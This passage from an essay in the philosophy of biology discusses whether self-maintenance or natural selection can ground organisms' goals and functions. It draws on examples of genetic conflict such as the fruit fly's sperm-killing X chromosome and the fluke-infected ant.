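If each reaction happens once, the network uses one A and one B and makes one A and two Bs. The spare B can make up for molecules that break down. The researchers found in simulations that organisations appear spontaneously when a network of reactions is large and complex enough, though they had not worked out exactly how large or complex. They say that every organisation is directed at maintaining itself from the moment it exists, and that the more resilient ones can stay that way when disturbed.

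They are right that selection can't start from nothing. It needs things that last long enough to reproduce, so some kind of self-maintenance probably came first. But a network that replaces its own molecules need not have survival as a goal. A flame also keeps itself going, by heating the fuel it burns. Capraru notes that a candle flame straightens up after the wind bends it, but only because hot air rises, not because the flame adjusts to the wind. Resilience is a higher standard than lasting, but the project holds that all organisations have the goal of survival from the start, which would be before they are resilient.

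Nahas (2025) objects in *Organisms as Agents* that theories of goals based on feedback or genetic programs leave out the agent that a goal must belong to. An artefact such as a knife has a purpose only because someone makes or uses it for something, so artefacts can't be the model for explaining organisms' goals. For Nahas, agents are systems that pursue a particular way of life, and their many activities fit together over the whole of it. This would exclude the two reactions above. It also means that the selection of a trait can't by itself explain a goal, because there must first be an animal that has the goal.

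Reproduction is the main difficulty for self-maintenance accounts. Sperm do nothing to maintain the male that produces them. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that sperm have a function on these accounts only if several generations count as a single self-maintaining system. The function would then depend on how earlier sperm helped bring about later ones, the kind of history Wright described. Capraru gives the example of *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rodents seek out cats. When a cat eats the rodent, the parasite can reproduce. The behaviour seems to have the function of spreading the parasite, but it gets the rodent killed and so doesn't maintain the system it belongs to.

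The same difficulty applies to drives. Hunger and thirst help to keep an animal alive, so they could be refinements of an older tendency to survive. A drive to mate, or to defend the young at the risk of death, is much harder to see this way. Selection can favour behaviour that shortens an animal's life, so it must do more than improve the pursuit of survival. Even with thirst, selection among animals that responded differently to dehydration explains why a dehydrated animal looks for water and not salt, which a general tendency to survive doesn't explain.

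### Genes that harm their bearers

Biologists often treat an organism as if it were trying to maximise its fitness. Okasha thinks this makes sense only when the organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved to serve one overall end. He compares this with people, whose actions we can make sense of by their goals only if those goals mostly fit together and the actions mostly promote them. In the same way, finding food, keeping warm and mating have to work together for us to treat them as parts of one plan.

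In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a version of the X chromosome that disrupts sperm production. Males normally make sperm with an X chromosome, which produce daughters, and sperm with a Y, which produce sons. Males with this version make no sperm with a Y and have far fewer working sperm in total.

A made-up example shows how this version can spread:

| | Normal male | Male with the sperm-killing version |
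|---|---|---|
| Offspring | 10 | 7 |
| Copies of his X chromosome passed on | 5 | 7 |
| Average copies passed on of a gene on another chromosome | 5 | 3.5 |

The male loses three offspring, but his X chromosome leaves two more copies. Selection on the chromosome favours the sperm-killing version, while most of his other genes would do better without it. Okasha says a biologist who assumed that everything in the fly served its own reproduction would misunderstand how it makes sperm.

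Another of his examples is an ant infected by the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*. Every evening the ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass and clamps its jaws around the tip. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, and the fluke needs to be eaten to complete its life cycle. The ant's search for food evolved because it helped ants, but its climbing evolved because it helped flukes. Okasha says it is as if the ant were pursuing two incompatible goals at once.

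The ant also shows why we need to distinguish the source of a goal from its owner. Suppose the fluke made grass tips attractive to the ant, so that the ant searched for them and tried different routes to reach them. Reaching the tip might then be the ant's goal, in at least the broad sense, even though selection had favoured the behaviour because it benefited the fluke. If the fluke instead controlled the ant's legs and jaws directly, the ant might have no such goal. The selective advantage to the fluke could be the same in both cases.

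Okasha thinks such conflicts are the exception, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress them. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, for example, the two versions of a gene usually have an equal chance of being included. Cells can also destroy themselves, and some parts of the cell come from only one parent, which prevents competition between two sets. Because the genes in an organism mostly benefit from the same outcomes, its traits mostly work together. Okasha concludes that treating fitness as an organism's goal is more than an idle metaphor, because it captures this cooperation and a list of each trait's functions does not.

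But he means only that we can treat the organism *as if* it had this goal. Unity of purpose concerns why an organism's traits evolved, and a plant can have it without wanting anything. Even the metaphor is unreliable for the fly, because its genes don't all benefit from the same thing. The fly's drives could still be goals. A fly with the sperm-killing chromosome can look for water as persistently as any other fly, and what it is looking for depends on how its thirst works, not on whether all its genes benefit equally from its offspring.

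Robert Trivers and David Haig have suggested that genetic conflict could also divide a mind. Some genes work differently depending on which parent they came from. A gene from the father gains nothing from the mother's future young by other males, while other genes in the same animal may benefit from them. Trivers thinks people may therefore have a "paternal self" and a "maternal self" that are often in conflict. Okasha calls the idea speculative and takes no position on it. If it were true, selection would have given a single person conflicting goals, with no overall goal of fitness for them to serve.

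### From "selected for" to "good" and "ought"

Thirst can succeed or fail at what selection favoured it for, but success of this kind need not be good for the animal. In Okasha's third example, an imaginary mouse has a gene that makes her kill any of her pups that don't carry a copy of it. The gene could spread if the surviving pups did well enough on the extra milk and care. Killing pups would then be what the behaviour was selected for, and it would succeed whenever those pups died. This would not be good for the pups, and the mother would leave fewer offspring.

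Bedau goes further and imagines selection where nothing can benefit. In a world without life, crystals grow, break up and pass on their patterns to new crystals. Some patterns spread because they are better at this than others. That is natural selection, but Nguyen agrees with Bedau that nothing in that world has a function, because nothing happens for the sake of anything. A defender of selected effects could restrict functions to living things, but then a trait's function would depend on belonging to a living thing as well as on selection.

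Philosophers who explain functions by selection often call them "normative", usually meaning only that a part can malfunction. Capraru, following Millikan, compares this kind of norm to an average, which things can depart from without being any worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that supporters of these theories may all agree that we can't infer what ought to happen from a function without further premises. For example, we can use the theory to conclude that a heart is failing to do what hearts were selected for, but to conclude that someone ought to treat it, we also need to assume that the patient's life or health matters.

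Nguyen disagrees with them about functions, arguing that explaining something by its function implies that it does some good. But this doesn't help anyone who wants to derive value from selection, because Nguyen thinks that a trait can have a function without selection and that selection can occur without producing functions. If Nguyen is right, value has to come from what benefits a living thing, whatever its history.

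Even when satisfying a drive is usually good for an animal, it may not be what the animal should do now. A patient who has to go without water in the last hours before an operation may become very thirsty. The thirst is working as it did in the ancestors who survived because of it, and the patient wants water. But drinking so soon before the anaesthetic could be dangerous, so the patient has a good reason to wait until after the operation.
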